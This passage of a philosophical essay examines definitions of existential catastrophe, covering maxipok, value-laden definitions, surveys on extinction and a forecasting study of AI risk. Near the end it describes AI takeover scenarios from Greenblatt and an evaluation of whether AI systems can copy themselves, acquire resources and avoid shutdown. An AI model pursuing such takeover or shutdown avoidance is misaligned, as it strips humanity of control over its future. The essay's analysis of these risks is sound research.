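He could lower the bar to, say, 10^18 utilons, which the happy Earth would pass. But then a civilisation that could have settled galaxies and instead became confined to Earth forever would not have suffered an existential catastrophe, even though Bostrom wanted the term to cover that kind of loss. So people who disagree about whether staying on Earth would be a catastrophe will also disagree about where to put the bar.

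An absolute bar also works only if humanity could have reached it. If interstellar travel is impossible, the best available future might be the happy Earth, at 10^19 utilons. Human extinction would then not remove any future above 10^30, because none was possible. Kiely means to include extinction, so he would need to add it separately.

Other writers use "disappointing future" more narrowly than he does. Michael Dickens (2020), in *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*, describes a civilisation that continues for millennia without anything particularly bad happening but never comes close to its potential. It might never leave the solar system, or might let wild animals go on suffering as they do now. Dickens distinguishes such futures from existential catastrophes but thinks they could be nearly as bad or even worse. Kiely uses the phrase for the results of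 some existential catastrophes. The loss is the same size on either usage, and we seem to learn little, if anything, by deciding whether to count it as an existential catastrophe.

### "Still capable of reaching"

Another problem is Kiely's condition that the world be "still capable of reaching" the bar. In Greaves's case of a dictatorship with a narrow escape hatch, people have about a 1 percent chance of overthrowing the regime. If they could then build an astronomically good future, the world is still capable of reaching the bar, so the takeover does not count as an existential catastrophe. Defining potential as the best future still open fails for the same reason.

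Using expected value does not help here. If escape would lead to a future worth 10^40 utilons, a 1 percent chance of escape has an expected value of 10^38, which is 100 million times the bar. Even a one in ten billion chance would meet it. An absolute bar on expected value is easy to pass whenever the best futures are worth vastly more than the bar.

A better repair would be to define an existential catastrophe by how much it reduces humanity's probability of passing the bar. The threshold might be a reduction of at least 90 percent, for example. If the takeover reduced the probability from 50 percent to 1 percent, it would count, because that is a 98 percent reduction. This definition needs two arbitrary numbers instead of one, but it gives sensible answers in the cases of the superb AI future and the escape hatch.

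This repaired version is an expected-value definition with a very simple value function, which assigns 1 to every future above 10^30 utilons and 0 to every other future. That may be acceptable for deciding what to call a catastrophe, but it is a poor way to decide what to do, because it gives no reason to prefer a future worth 10^40 utilons to one worth 10^31.

### Maxipok

Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, similarly counts every outcome without an existential catastrophe as OK and does not distinguish between OK outcomes. Bostrom had earlier written that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

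In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue against maxipok with an imaginary case. Advanced bioweapons enable small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth, and there is a 1 percent chance that one will do so this century. The world's governments could remove this danger by forming a strong world government. But this government would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5 percent less valuable at all future times.

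They divide the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one, counting existential catastrophe itself as 0. The subscript b marks the baseline, in which people waste whatever time or money they could have used, and x marks the action. The overall gain is then

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

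The first part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the rest is the gain from making the surviving future better. If the future is worth 100 without the world government, the numbers in their example are

(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4.

The world government makes the future worse on balance, but it is the right choice under maxipok because a 5 percent loss is not an existential catastrophe. With these numbers, removing the 1 percent risk would justify giving up at most 1 percent of the future's value.

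Lowering maxipok's threshold for existential catastrophe would give the right result in this case but the wrong one in a similar case. Suppose a 5 percent loss counted as an existential catastrophe, as it would under the line Bensinger considered for "hyperastronomical" ones. The world government would then be certain to cause one, so people following maxipok would correctly reject it. But if the terrorists had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, the expected value would be 80 without the world government and 95 with it. The world government would now be better, but maxipok with the lower threshold would still reject it, because a 20 percent chance of catastrophe is less than a 100 percent chance.

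Maxipok gives no weight to a 5 percent loss if the threshold for existential catastrophe is strict, and gives it as much weight as extinction if the threshold is loose. No threshold weighs both losses correctly, because maxipok counts only catastrophes. The problem would disappear if intermediate losses hardly ever occurred.

### Whether futures are all or nothing

Bostrom seems to have recognized this. MacAskill and Assadi quote him as saying that the concept of existential risk is most useful when nearly all the likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if many plausible futures vary continuously in how good they are.

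They call the assumption that futures divide in this way "Dichotomy". Under this assumption, the value humanity adds to the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or very high, and nothing we do can lead to anything in between. If so, the only way to improve the future much is to follow maxipok and move probability from the bad group of futures to the good one.

One argument for Dichotomy is that decent civilisations tend to get better. Bostrom mentions the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible track. As MacAskill and Assadi understand him, a society good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value would probably go on to achieve 90 percent. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures whatever comes close enough, but they doubt that everyone would be drawn in. An immortal dictator might work out what was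 morally best and not care, or might avoid moral arguments so as never to be persuaded.

Another argument is that there may be a limit to how good things can get. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, without war and with hardly any suffering among animals. By their own intuitions, no future could be so much better that it would be worth giving up this one for a 0.1 percent chance of it and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. If this utopia is already close to the limit, many other good futures should be too. (Over a billion years it would produce only 10^20 happy years, so it would fall short of Kiely's bar by a factor of ten billion.)

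A limit on how good things can get supports Dichotomy only if it is low enough for most surviving civilisations to come near it, but not so low that the world is near it already. There is no obvious limit to how *bad* things can get, since a solar system full of tormented beings seems about ten times worse if it contains ten times as many of them. Terrible futures would then differ enormously in how bad they are, and making one less terrible could matter as much as preventing a catastrophe.

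The remaining argument, by contrast, is based on the assumption that the best things are vastly better than anything else. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources. If valorium is thousands of times better than the alternatives, a civilisation that produces it has an extremely good future, and the future of any other civilisation has almost no value by comparison.

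The evidence for this is thin. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave the same way. MacAskill and Assadi also point out that the *likely* arrangements of matter may still have value even though nearly all *possible* ones are worthless, just as General Motors produces working cars even though almost no arrangement of matter is one.

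They are undecided about whether valorium exists, but think that Dichotomy would probably fail even if it did, because different groups may control different parts of the universe. If one group produces valorium and controls 30 percent of the stars, the future is worth about 30 percent of the best possible future. Such shares need not be close to 0 or 100 percent. This seems to be their best argument, since it does not depend on any particular view of how good the best things are.

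They also appeal to uncertainty. Someone who gives some weight to Dichotomy and some to a more even spread of futures should, on average, expect some futures in the middle. They admit that this doesn't follow immediately, because the futures at stake might be so much better if Dichotomy is true that Dichotomy dominates the average. But showing this would require comparing amounts of value across moral theories, and there is no agreed way to do that.

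Even if middling futures are possible, maxipok might still hold if only existential catastrophes had lasting effects. But MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and groups that settled different star systems might be able to defend them forever. Decisions made just before such a lock-in could permanently make the future a little better or worse.

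A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that most lock-ins which move us away from the best outcomes would probably leave the future less than 10 percent as good. Those lock-ins would then be existential catastrophes, which people following maxipok would try to prevent. The commenter accepted that there would be exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a group that used its half well and one that did not. But if the claim held for most lock-ins, maxipok could still be a decent guide to many decisions. Neither side has much evidence about how often lock-ins would be that severe.

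### Dropping the category

Stein-Perlman would avoid these problems by talking about expected value instead of existential risk. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* gives several further reasons for this. One is that people should use categories for things that differ in kind, such as plants and animals, and not for things that differ mainly in size, such as mountains and hills. Extinction arguably differs in kind from survival, but a future with 11 percent of its possible value does not differ in kind from one with 9 percent.

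The same essay objects that a single term covers two separate questions, how long civilisation will last and how good life will be while it does. It also finds no sharp line between disasters from which humanity can recover and those from which it cannot. On the author's model, even the 2008 financial crisis slightly increased the chance of premature extinction. Two disasters on the same side of any such line can differ greatly in how likely they are and how easily people could prevent them, so anyone choosing which to work on preventing has to estimate expected value anyway.

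The author also thinks the vocabulary has made a tentative idea look settled. Bostrom introduced maxipok as "at best" a rule of thumb, but people have come to treat it more like a principle, and the author knows of no rigorous defence of this change.

On MacAskill's estimates, an exclusive focus on existential catastrophe could leave out much larger gains from improving the future we get if we survive. He puts the chance of avoiding a near-total loss at 80 percent, and the value of the future if we avoid it at 10 percent of the best feasible. Eliminating the remaining risk would add 2 percent of the best feasible value (20 percent of 10). Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72 percent (80 percent of 90), which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of the surviving future from 10 percent of the best to just 12.5 percent would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

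These figures compare solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his view is that making good futures better may be harder than preventing disasters. He claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. *Against Maxipok*, a summary of his paper with Assadi by Forethought, the research group that published the paper, also stresses that the argument does not make reducing existential risk less valuable in absolute terms.

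### What a category is still good for

Expected value is the better tool for choosing between actions when people can estimate it, but they often cannot, and a category requires less precise information. Suppose one person thinks a world dictatorship would destroy 93 percent of the future's value and another thinks it would destroy 99.9 percent. They disagree by a factor of 70 about how much would remain, but they can agree that the dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe under a 90 percent rule. To agree on an expected value, they would also have to settle the size of the loss.

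This works because both estimates are on the same side of the threshold. Bensinger left "drastically" undefined in his survey for a similar reason. Many of the AI catastrophes that researchers describe would destroy at least 98 percent of the future's value, and he did not want respondents to spend time on whether the threshold was 50 percent or 80. Similarly, it makes no difference whether α is 0.5 or 0.9 for an engineered pandemic that might kill everyone.

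A category also helps people decide where to look. Nobody can estimate how every event would affect the next billion years, so people have to start with some of them. Even MacAskill and Assadi, who criticize maxipok, draw a line for this purpose. They want people to work on "grand challenges", which they define as events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. Their line is a hundred times lower than Bensinger's and includes improvements as well as losses, but it still excludes an event where those decisions could change expected value by only 0.09 percent.

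Their line is less troublesome because they do not treat everything beyond it as equally important. They use it to pick out decisions worth studying, and expected value is then supposed to measure how much each one matters. People could use "existential catastrophe" in the same way, to pick out the worst dangers while still comparing them by how much each would destroy and how likely it is.

For middling futures, anyone who uses the term should give a percentage and say what it is a percentage of. Zhang told Bensinger he would have preferred a question about a loss of more than some stated percentage, and Bensinger agreed he would probably word it that way another time. Zhang also suggested asking what fraction of the future's value people expected to be lost, which would need no threshold.

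## Whose values a value-based definition uses

Two people who agree on a percentage and a baseline may still use very different value functions to measure the loss. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp think this is a reason to stop defining existential risk by lost value. They circulated *Democratising Risk* in 2021 and published a version as a book chapter in 2024. In 2021, Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

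Cremer and Kemp argue that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three beliefs. Transhumanists think it would be valuable to explore forms of life beyond the human. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, no matter who has it or when they live. Strong longtermists think that, in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever they expect to be best for the very long run. Anyone who holds all three beliefs will think a high-tech future full of happy posthumans is enormously valuable, and that failing to reach it would be a catastrophe. They describe this approach as an ideal type, so they do not claim that every writer in the field accepts all of it.

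They then argue that few people share these beliefs, citing a survey in which only 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family of theories that includes utilitarianism. The survey is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone can think that a world with more happy lives is better without thinking that people must always bring about the best world. Value-based definitions need only the first belief. Greaves also cites philosophers who think extinction might be enormously bad for reasons that don't depend on adding up welfare.

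One of Cremer and Kemp's examples is more persuasive. Suppose people live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years, without major technological progress. Bostrom classifies this as permanent stagnation, so it is an existential catastrophe, just like a nuclear war that kills everyone next year. Cremer and Kemp think many people would find it strange to treat the two as morally equivalent. Bostrom could reply that some existential catastrophes are worse than others, but his maxipok rule treats them alike.

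They also argue that this matters outside philosophy. Most people in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and the field gets a lot of money from very rich donors. Its ideas have reached the British government and a report by the UN Secretary-General. If a small group's values determine which futures count as ruined, policies meant to protect everyone may protect what that group wants. For instance, a transhumanist may see slower technological progress as a threat, while other people see faster progress as a threat.

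Cremer and Kemp therefore want to divide the subject into four. "Extinction ethics" would cover whether and why human extinction is bad, and "existential ethics" would cover which forms of society are good or bad, now and in the far future. The other two parts would be the scientific study of what makes global catastrophes likely and of what makes extinction likely. The wider concept of existential risk would remain, since people would still use existential ethics to decide which surviving societies count as ruined. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with dystopias that are bad under most theories of value.

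### Three futures under three axiologies

An axiology is a theory of what makes one state of the world better than another. To see how much depends on it, compare extinction, a stable world dictatorship, and a happy civilisation that never leaves Earth. Suppose that humanity would otherwise settle other stars, where 1,000 trillion people would live freely, each with 10 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. The dictatorship would have just as many people, with 4 units of happiness and 6 of suffering each. The happy Earth would have 1 trillion people, with lives as good as those among the stars. (All these figures are invented, and the totals below are in trillions of units.)

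| Is it an existential catastrophe? | Total view | Person-affecting view | Only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painless extinction | Yes: loses all 9,000 | Bad only for the 8 billion people alive | No: suffering falls from 1,000 to 0 |
| World dictatorship | Yes: loses 11,000 | Yes, if its subjects' lives are worse than nothing | Yes: suffering rises to 6,000 |
| Happy Earth | Yes: loses 8,991 | No: nobody is worse off | No: suffering falls to 1 |

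On the total view, the value of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. The happy Earth has 99.9 percent less value than the free future, so it is an existential catastrophe and hardly better than extinction. Someone who finds this absurd probably disagrees with the total view or with the numbers, since the conclusion follows from them.

On a person-affecting view, roughly speaking, an outcome can only be worse if it is worse for somebody, so people who never exist lose nothing. This view has many versions, and Greaves thinks it is unclear what they imply about extinction. On a simple version, extinction is as bad as the deaths of the people alive at the time, and the trillions of people who then never exist make it no worse.

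The dictatorship is harder to judge on this view. A takeover would change who meets whom and therefore who is born, so the people born under the regime would not otherwise have existed. If their lives were worth living, the takeover would not have made them worse off. But in the example, their lives contain more suffering than happiness, and many people with person-affecting views think it is bad to create such lives.

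The last column shows an extreme version of the view that suffering comes first. On this version, extinction and staying on Earth both look like gains. Settling the stars would create a thousand times as much suffering as staying, so someone who holds this view might call settlement the existential catastrophe. A milder version counts happiness but gives suffering extra weight. With these figures, the free future is still good as long as a unit of suffering counts for less than ten units of happiness.

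Cremer and Kemp expect extinction to be the outcome that people with different values can most easily agree to avoid. In this comparison, there is more agreement about the dictatorship than about extinction, but that agreement depends on how miserable the regime is. If each of its subjects had 6 units of happiness and 4 of suffering, the loss under the total view would be 7,000 out of 9,000, or 78 percent, which is below a 90 percent threshold. Under the simple person-affecting view, only the harm to people alive at the takeover would count.

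The comparison also shows why extinction can fail as Greaves's benchmark for how bad an existential catastrophe must be. On the person-affecting view, the benchmark is only 8 billion deaths, so a disaster that killed nearly everyone would qualify even if the survivors rebuilt civilisation a century later. For someone who counts only suffering, extinction is not bad, so the benchmark is useless. Greaves accepts that such people need a different one. If the dictatorship were the benchmark, a total utilitarian using a 90 percent threshold would have to deny that extinction was an existential catastrophe, because extinction loses only 82 percent as much value as the dictatorship (9,000 out of 11,000).

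Even a convinced total utilitarian might not think extinction is so bad. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, points out that political and economic forecasts become unreliable within about ten years, whereas estimates of the future's value assume good lives for 100 million years or more. It argues that if we know nothing about whether the distant future will be good or bad, we should give the two possibilities equal probability. The expected value of the distant future is then zero, and extinction is bad mainly because of the people it kills.

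But this result requires complete ignorance. On the total view, even slight optimism about the future makes extinction enormously bad again. Suppose a good future worth 10^16 good lives has a 51 percent chance, and an equally bad future has a 49 percent chance. The expected value is 2 percent of 10^16, or 2 × 10^14 lives, which is 25,000 times the number of people now alive.

### Pointing to whatever is valuable

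Ord's definition may be neutral between moral views. In Linch Zhang's thread, Aird said it was as if the definition contained a "pointer", which in programming stores the location of information instead of the information itself. The pointer would refer to whatever moral theories people find credible, how credible they find them, and how they combine them. On this reading, Ord deliberately takes no position on whether staying on Earth forever would be an existential catastrophe, or whether a future containing only strange but in some sense happy digital minds would be one.

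This is a good answer to the objection that the definition itself contains one group's values. But anyone who wants to estimate existential risk now has to decide which particular values the definition refers to.

Suppose a researcher gives the total view a 10 percent chance of being right and the person-affecting view 90 percent. If she goes by the view she finds more likely, the happy Earth would not be an existential catastrophe. If she multiplies the loss on each view by her confidence in it, the total view contributes 0.1 × 8,991, or about 899, and the person-affecting view contributes nothing. The same calculation gives about 900 for extinction, because 8 billion deaths hardly affect the sum. The happy Earth then counts as an existential catastrophe because of a theory she thinks is probably false. Cremer and Kemp warn that methods like this tend to favour total utilitarianism once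 they include very large future populations. They also question whether the theories can be compared this way.

So the pointer does not determine what to count until someone has chosen a way of combining theories, and that choice can matter more than her confidence in each theory.

Ord proposes that humanity should first reduce existential risk to a low level and then take its time over a "Long Reflection" about what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that we cannot tell whether we have reached safety without knowing which outcomes would destroy our potential. They partly answer their own objection by noting that almost nobody wants to live in a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike could rule out many futures that different people consider good. People can therefore apply Ord's definition now to events that would destroy nearly all the plausible options.

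Leaving disagreements about values to the Long Reflection is much less helpful when every choice rules something out. Bostrom has suggested that worldwide surveillance and preventive policing might be needed to protect civilisation from some very dangerous inventions. Some people might accept this in order to survive, while others would see it as the kind of dystopia that existential risk reduction is supposed to prevent. Governments could not wait for the Long Reflection to settle that disagreement, because they would have to decide about the surveillance first.

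In practice, writers also supply values of their own. Cremer and Kemp note that the last chapter of *The Precipice* gives a lot of attention to settling space, and that the book treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might not see why such a life would ruin the future. Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's definition in one respect, because he states his commitments openly and readers can reject them. Kiely is similarly open in Linch Zhang's thread. He wants the term to exclude events that seem catastrophic only when a total utilitarian compares them with the best possible outcome. His usage is probably closer to how most people would use the word, but it is not neutral between theories of value.

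### What people say about extinction

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) provides some evidence about what people outside the field think. Schubert, Caviola and Faber adapted Parfit's question about peace and the two wars, asking people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if, like Parfit, those people saw a greater difference between the last two outcomes than between the first two.

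They put the question to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Some participants got a different version. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, participants were reminded to think about the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, they were told that if humanity survived, it would eventually enjoy a very long and much better future. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

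| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

The first row supports Cremer and Kemp. People who work on existential risk, or at least regard it as the most important cause, are very unrepresentative on the judgement that makes the concept important. But the gap is much smaller in the last row, which suggests that much of the disagreement may be about facts. In a separate American sample of 183, Schubert and colleagues found that people on average expected the future to be only slightly better than the present. Someone with that expectation could share Parfit's values and still think that less value is at stake.

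The same sample was asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, near the middle. The total view and the person-affecting view disagree on roughly this question.

The utopia version is not a clean test of that question either, because participants also read that if everyone died, all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever. The plain version did not mention this. Some participants may have changed their answer because of the lost culture rather than the happy lives. Schubert and colleagues also warn against treating answers to the plain version as people's considered views, since many participants seem not to have thought about the long term at all.

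In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked more directly whether extinction within the next century would be bad. In the two American samples, 69 percent of 185 people and 66 percent of 251 people said it would, as did 70 percent of 143 people in China. Between 6 and 10 percent in each sample said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Greaves's benchmark would therefore not work for nearly a third of participants. Participants' strongest reasons for thinking extinction bad included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Only the last of these is about suffering, and none is simply a sum of future happiness.

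How highly Americans prioritized reducing extinction risk depended on the question. In the first American sample, 63 percent agreed that it should be society's very highest priority. In the second, people ranked eight issues and on average put it sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 percent, but the median respondent said the chance would have to be 30 percent for prevention to come first.

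In a study of 568 Americans, Coleman and colleagues also gave some participants a short course in expected value reasoning, with practice problems. The course did not change how they ranked extinction against other issues. People's priorities may therefore not rest on expected value, which would weaken the claim that an expected-value definition captures what most people care about. But Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that participants may already have been reasoning in roughly that way, or may not have known how to apply the course to extinction.

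Neither set of studies covered a stable dictatorship or a happy civilisation confined to Earth, so there is no comparable evidence on two of the three futures. The participants were volunteers from online panels, or students, in only three countries. ORI's *The End of the World*, a research project that began in May 2025, is due to include nationally representative surveys about extinction. Its investigators describe the existing literature as "scanty".

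Better surveys could show that a definition does not match what most people value. That would matter to anyone who claims to speak for humanity, but it would not show which values are correct. Cremer and Kemp accept this and say that an unrepresentative view may still be right.

### Letting more people decide

Cremer and Kemp propose using a wider range of definitions and giving more people a say. They want researchers from more varied backgrounds, and assemblies in which ordinary citizens discuss what futures they want and which risks are worth taking. Citizens would also have to approve policies meant to reduce existential risk, since they would bear the consequences.

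One reason they give for this is that the future of humanity is a shared project, so anyone who wants to exclude some people's views needs a compelling argument. Another is that voters are likely to block extreme measures, such as sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a galactic utopia. They also cite work by Hong and Page suggesting that diverse groups can solve problems more accurately than less diverse groups whose members are individually better at solving them. This finding seems more useful for estimating the chance of a crop failure than for valuing the happy Earth, unless there are moral facts for a group to discover.

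The survey results are a good reason for discussion. A short reminder about the long term raised the British figure from 23 to 50 percent, so people's first answers can hardly be settled convictions. But describing a utopia raised it to 77 percent, so much would also depend on who wrote the briefing papers. An assembly would probably need briefings from people with several different theories of value. Even then, a vote could decide which definition a government should use without giving the losing side any reason to change its mind about which futures are catastrophic.

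Cremer and Kemp also suggest that researchers could, without an assembly, say which risks threaten a broad range of values and which threaten only a particular idea of humanity's potential. A miserable world dictatorship would go in the first group and a happy Earth in the second. Readers who did not share the values behind the second group could then leave it out.

### Counting deaths is also a choice

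People who prefer value-based definitions can make the same complaint about event-based ones. A definition based on deaths leaves out a catastrophe that makes everyone sterile, because nobody dies earlier than they otherwise would have. It also leaves out the loss of freedom, so someone who would rather die than live under a tyranny could fairly say that it uses other people's values. A definition based on extinction also requires a choice about which beings count. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to concentrate on *Homo sapiens*, partly because researchers can ask existing humans what they want. Greaves's definition of extinction, by contrast, allows for successors of other kinds.

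Even the word "risk" may contain a value judgement. In *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009), the philosopher Niklas Möller discusses "thick" concepts, which combine description and evaluation. For example, "cruel" describes how someone behaves and also condemns it. He argues that the two form a whole, and that it is a mistake to treat such a concept as a factual description with an evaluation added. A project summary published by CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, applies this view to risk and safety.

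The concept of risk also has a factual part. Sven Ove Hansson's entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who does not know whether grass snakes are poisonous. She is uncertain, but in ordinary usage there is no risk that one will poison her, because grass snakes have no poison. On Möller's account, calling something a risk also implies that it would be bad. A person who would welcome human extinction might therefore speak of its "chance" or "probability" instead of its risk. Researchers who want to avoid the judgement can use those words too, so this part of the complaint is easy to answer.

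The choice of what to measure is harder to avoid, but it does not make all definitions equally dependent on values. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, Alexandrova calls an empirical generalisation a "mixed claim" if it is about something whose definition relies on a normative standard. "Long commutes reduce well-being" would be a mixed claim, because measuring well-being requires a view about what is good for someone. In *Value-Added Science*, she distinguishes this from other ways values enter science, such as by influencing which topics researchers study or how much evidence they require.

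"World dictatorships usually cause existential catastrophes" is a mixed claim on a value-based definition. "Viruses of this type usually kill everyone they infect" is not a mixed claim, even if a scientist studies the viruses because she thinks death is bad. The counter-charge is therefore correct that values influence both kinds of definition. They affect which questions researchers ask under either one, but only under a value-based definition can they also change the answers.

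Alexandrova wants scientists to keep using mixed claims, because without them they would have little to say about well-being, health or freedom, but she wants principles for using them properly. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, she says objectivity in this field depends on making value judgements openly, involving the relevant parties, and being able to justify the judgements in public. Cremer and Kemp take a similar view. They accept that risk analysis will always be partly value-laden, and ask researchers to state their moral assumptions. The disagreement is mostly about how much of the subject can be studied without such judgements.

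Her standard is harder to meet for existential risk than for well-being. Researchers studying commuters' well-being can ask commuters what matters to them. Most of the people affected by an existential catastrophe would be born long afterwards, or never, so nobody can include them in the discussion.

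## How the definition changes forecasts and survey answers

Anyone who asks people for the probability of an existential catastrophe has to tell them what would count as one. A forecasting question also needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for judging later whether the event happened. Such rules are hard to write for a loss of potential. They are easier to write for deaths or lost output, but then the forecasts may leave out much of what people fear.

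The Forecasting Research Institute ran into both problems in a project on AI in April and May 2023. It chose people who disagreed, eleven "skeptics" and eleven "concerned" participants, for eight weeks of reading, debate and forecasting. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters (highly skilled generalist forecasters) and two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. The skeptics had all given AI less than a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the institute expected the concerned participants to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10 percent.

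### From lost potential to a million years

The researchers first wanted a definition close to Ord's. They interviewed experts and repeatedly reconsidered the wording, but could not find satisfying resolution criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" and had even more trouble with lost potential. Their advisers from the concerned side thought extinction and unrecoverable collapse would cover enough of the danger, so the researchers left out dystopia and lost potential.

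Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the final version. An existential catastrophe happens if at least one of these things does:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- The world's annual GDP stays under $1 trillion, in 2022 dollars, for a million years or more without a break, starting before 2100.
- The number of humans stays under 1 million for a million years or more without a break, starting before 2100.

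Further rules define "human" and "cause." A biological creature counts as human if it descends from the humans of 2022 through a chain of live births, if it can have fertile offspring with them, or if at least half of an imaginary panel of 100 biology professors from 2022 would classify it as *Homo*. AI counts as the cause if more than 80 percent of a panel of researchers believe that the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI made after 2022. The project's funder employs these researchers, half of whom work on global health and half on long-run risks.

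As an exception, if all humans choose to become digital, this does not count as an existential catastrophe, even though no biological humans are left. This does not follow from the definition of a human, since digital people would fail at least the first two tests. The exception was presumably added because a change that everyone chose does not seem catastrophic. Another panel would settle unclear cases, which might include people agreeing to the change under pressure. So even here, the researchers used a judgement about which futures are bad to decide what the observable criteria should exclude.

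The thresholds are severe. A trillion dollars is roughly 1 percent of world output in 2022, and a million people is one in 8,000 of those now alive. Suppose a nuclear war leaves 100 million people farming at subsistence level, each producing $1,000 worth of goods a year. World output is then $0.1 trillion, which counts as an existential catastrophe if it lasts a million years. Greaves's case of an Earth that can permanently support only a billion people does not count, because at $12,000 each they would produce $12 trillion. A rich global dictatorship does not count however long it lasts, nor does a collapse from which people recover after 900,000 years.

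The criteria use a million years to mean "permanent", which makes them exact, but nobody in 2100 could confirm either a permanent collapse or an extinction. Still, the criteria give all 22 participants the same thing to estimate.

### Sharing a definition and still disagreeing

At the start, the median skeptic gave AI a 0.10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 25 percent. After eight weeks, the medians were 0.12 and 20 percent. Final individual forecasts ranged from 0.0001 to 2 percent among the skeptics and from 2.4 to 55 percent among the concerned participants.

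Both groups used the same written criteria, so the definition cannot explain a difference this large unless they read it differently. The two sides also seemed to understand each other, since they could summarise each other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, what goals it would develop, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, while the concerned participants put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps.

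The researchers then looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. To measure its effect, the researchers took every possible pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant. In the middle pair, one person gave existential catastrophe a probability of 0.20 percent and the other gave it 22.9, a gap of 22.7 points. They expected the answer to shrink that gap to about 21.5 points, or by roughly 5 percent. (The 22.7 points belong to this pair. The two groups' final medians are just under 20 points apart.)

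This supports one argument for observable definitions, which is that people who share one can work out which facts would change their estimates and by how much. In this case, though, they found that most of their disagreement would remain after any check they could think of to make by 2030.

### Takeovers that leave people alive

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the criteria covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from an AI takeover. He did not see why a takeover would usually wreck the economy or reduce humanity to under a million people. He expected that, by default, the economy would grow enormously and whoever was in power would keep some humans alive.

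In one of his scenarios, AI systems seize control by force and kill billions, but many people survive and receive perhaps a billionth or a trillionth of all resources, still enough to support a vast digital population if they want one. In another, nobody dies. AI systems gain legal rights, compete peacefully in the economy, and gradually acquire most of the world's wealth and power through their work. In a third, AI systems kill all but a few hundred thousand people, preserve some of them by freezing, and later restore a human population. None of these scenarios meets the criteria, because output stays high in all three and the population in the third does not stay low for a million years.

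Greenblatt counts all of these takeovers as existential catastrophes because humanity loses control of its future. He accepts that people might disagree about the peaceful version, since everyone alive at the time could live a full and comfortable life. His estimate covers only takeovers. He thinks a human dictatorship locked in with the help of AI, or a world that went collectively insane, would probably not meet the criteria.

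If Greenblatt is right, the choice of criteria could greatly change the estimate. Someone who shared his expectations and answered 5 percent to the institute's question would put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at about 20 percent.

The researchers replied that the criteria seemed to have captured much of the risk for the concerned participants in their study. They had also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. The median concerned participant answered 32 percent, which is higher than the 20 percent for existential catastrophe but not several times higher. This is fair evidence about violent takeovers but little evidence about peaceful ones, because the question about killing counts only deaths.

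Another result suggests that the concerned participants expected something the criteria leave out. One of the six who lowered their forecasts during the project did so partly by moving probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover". That part of the reduction did not reflect greater hope of keeping control.

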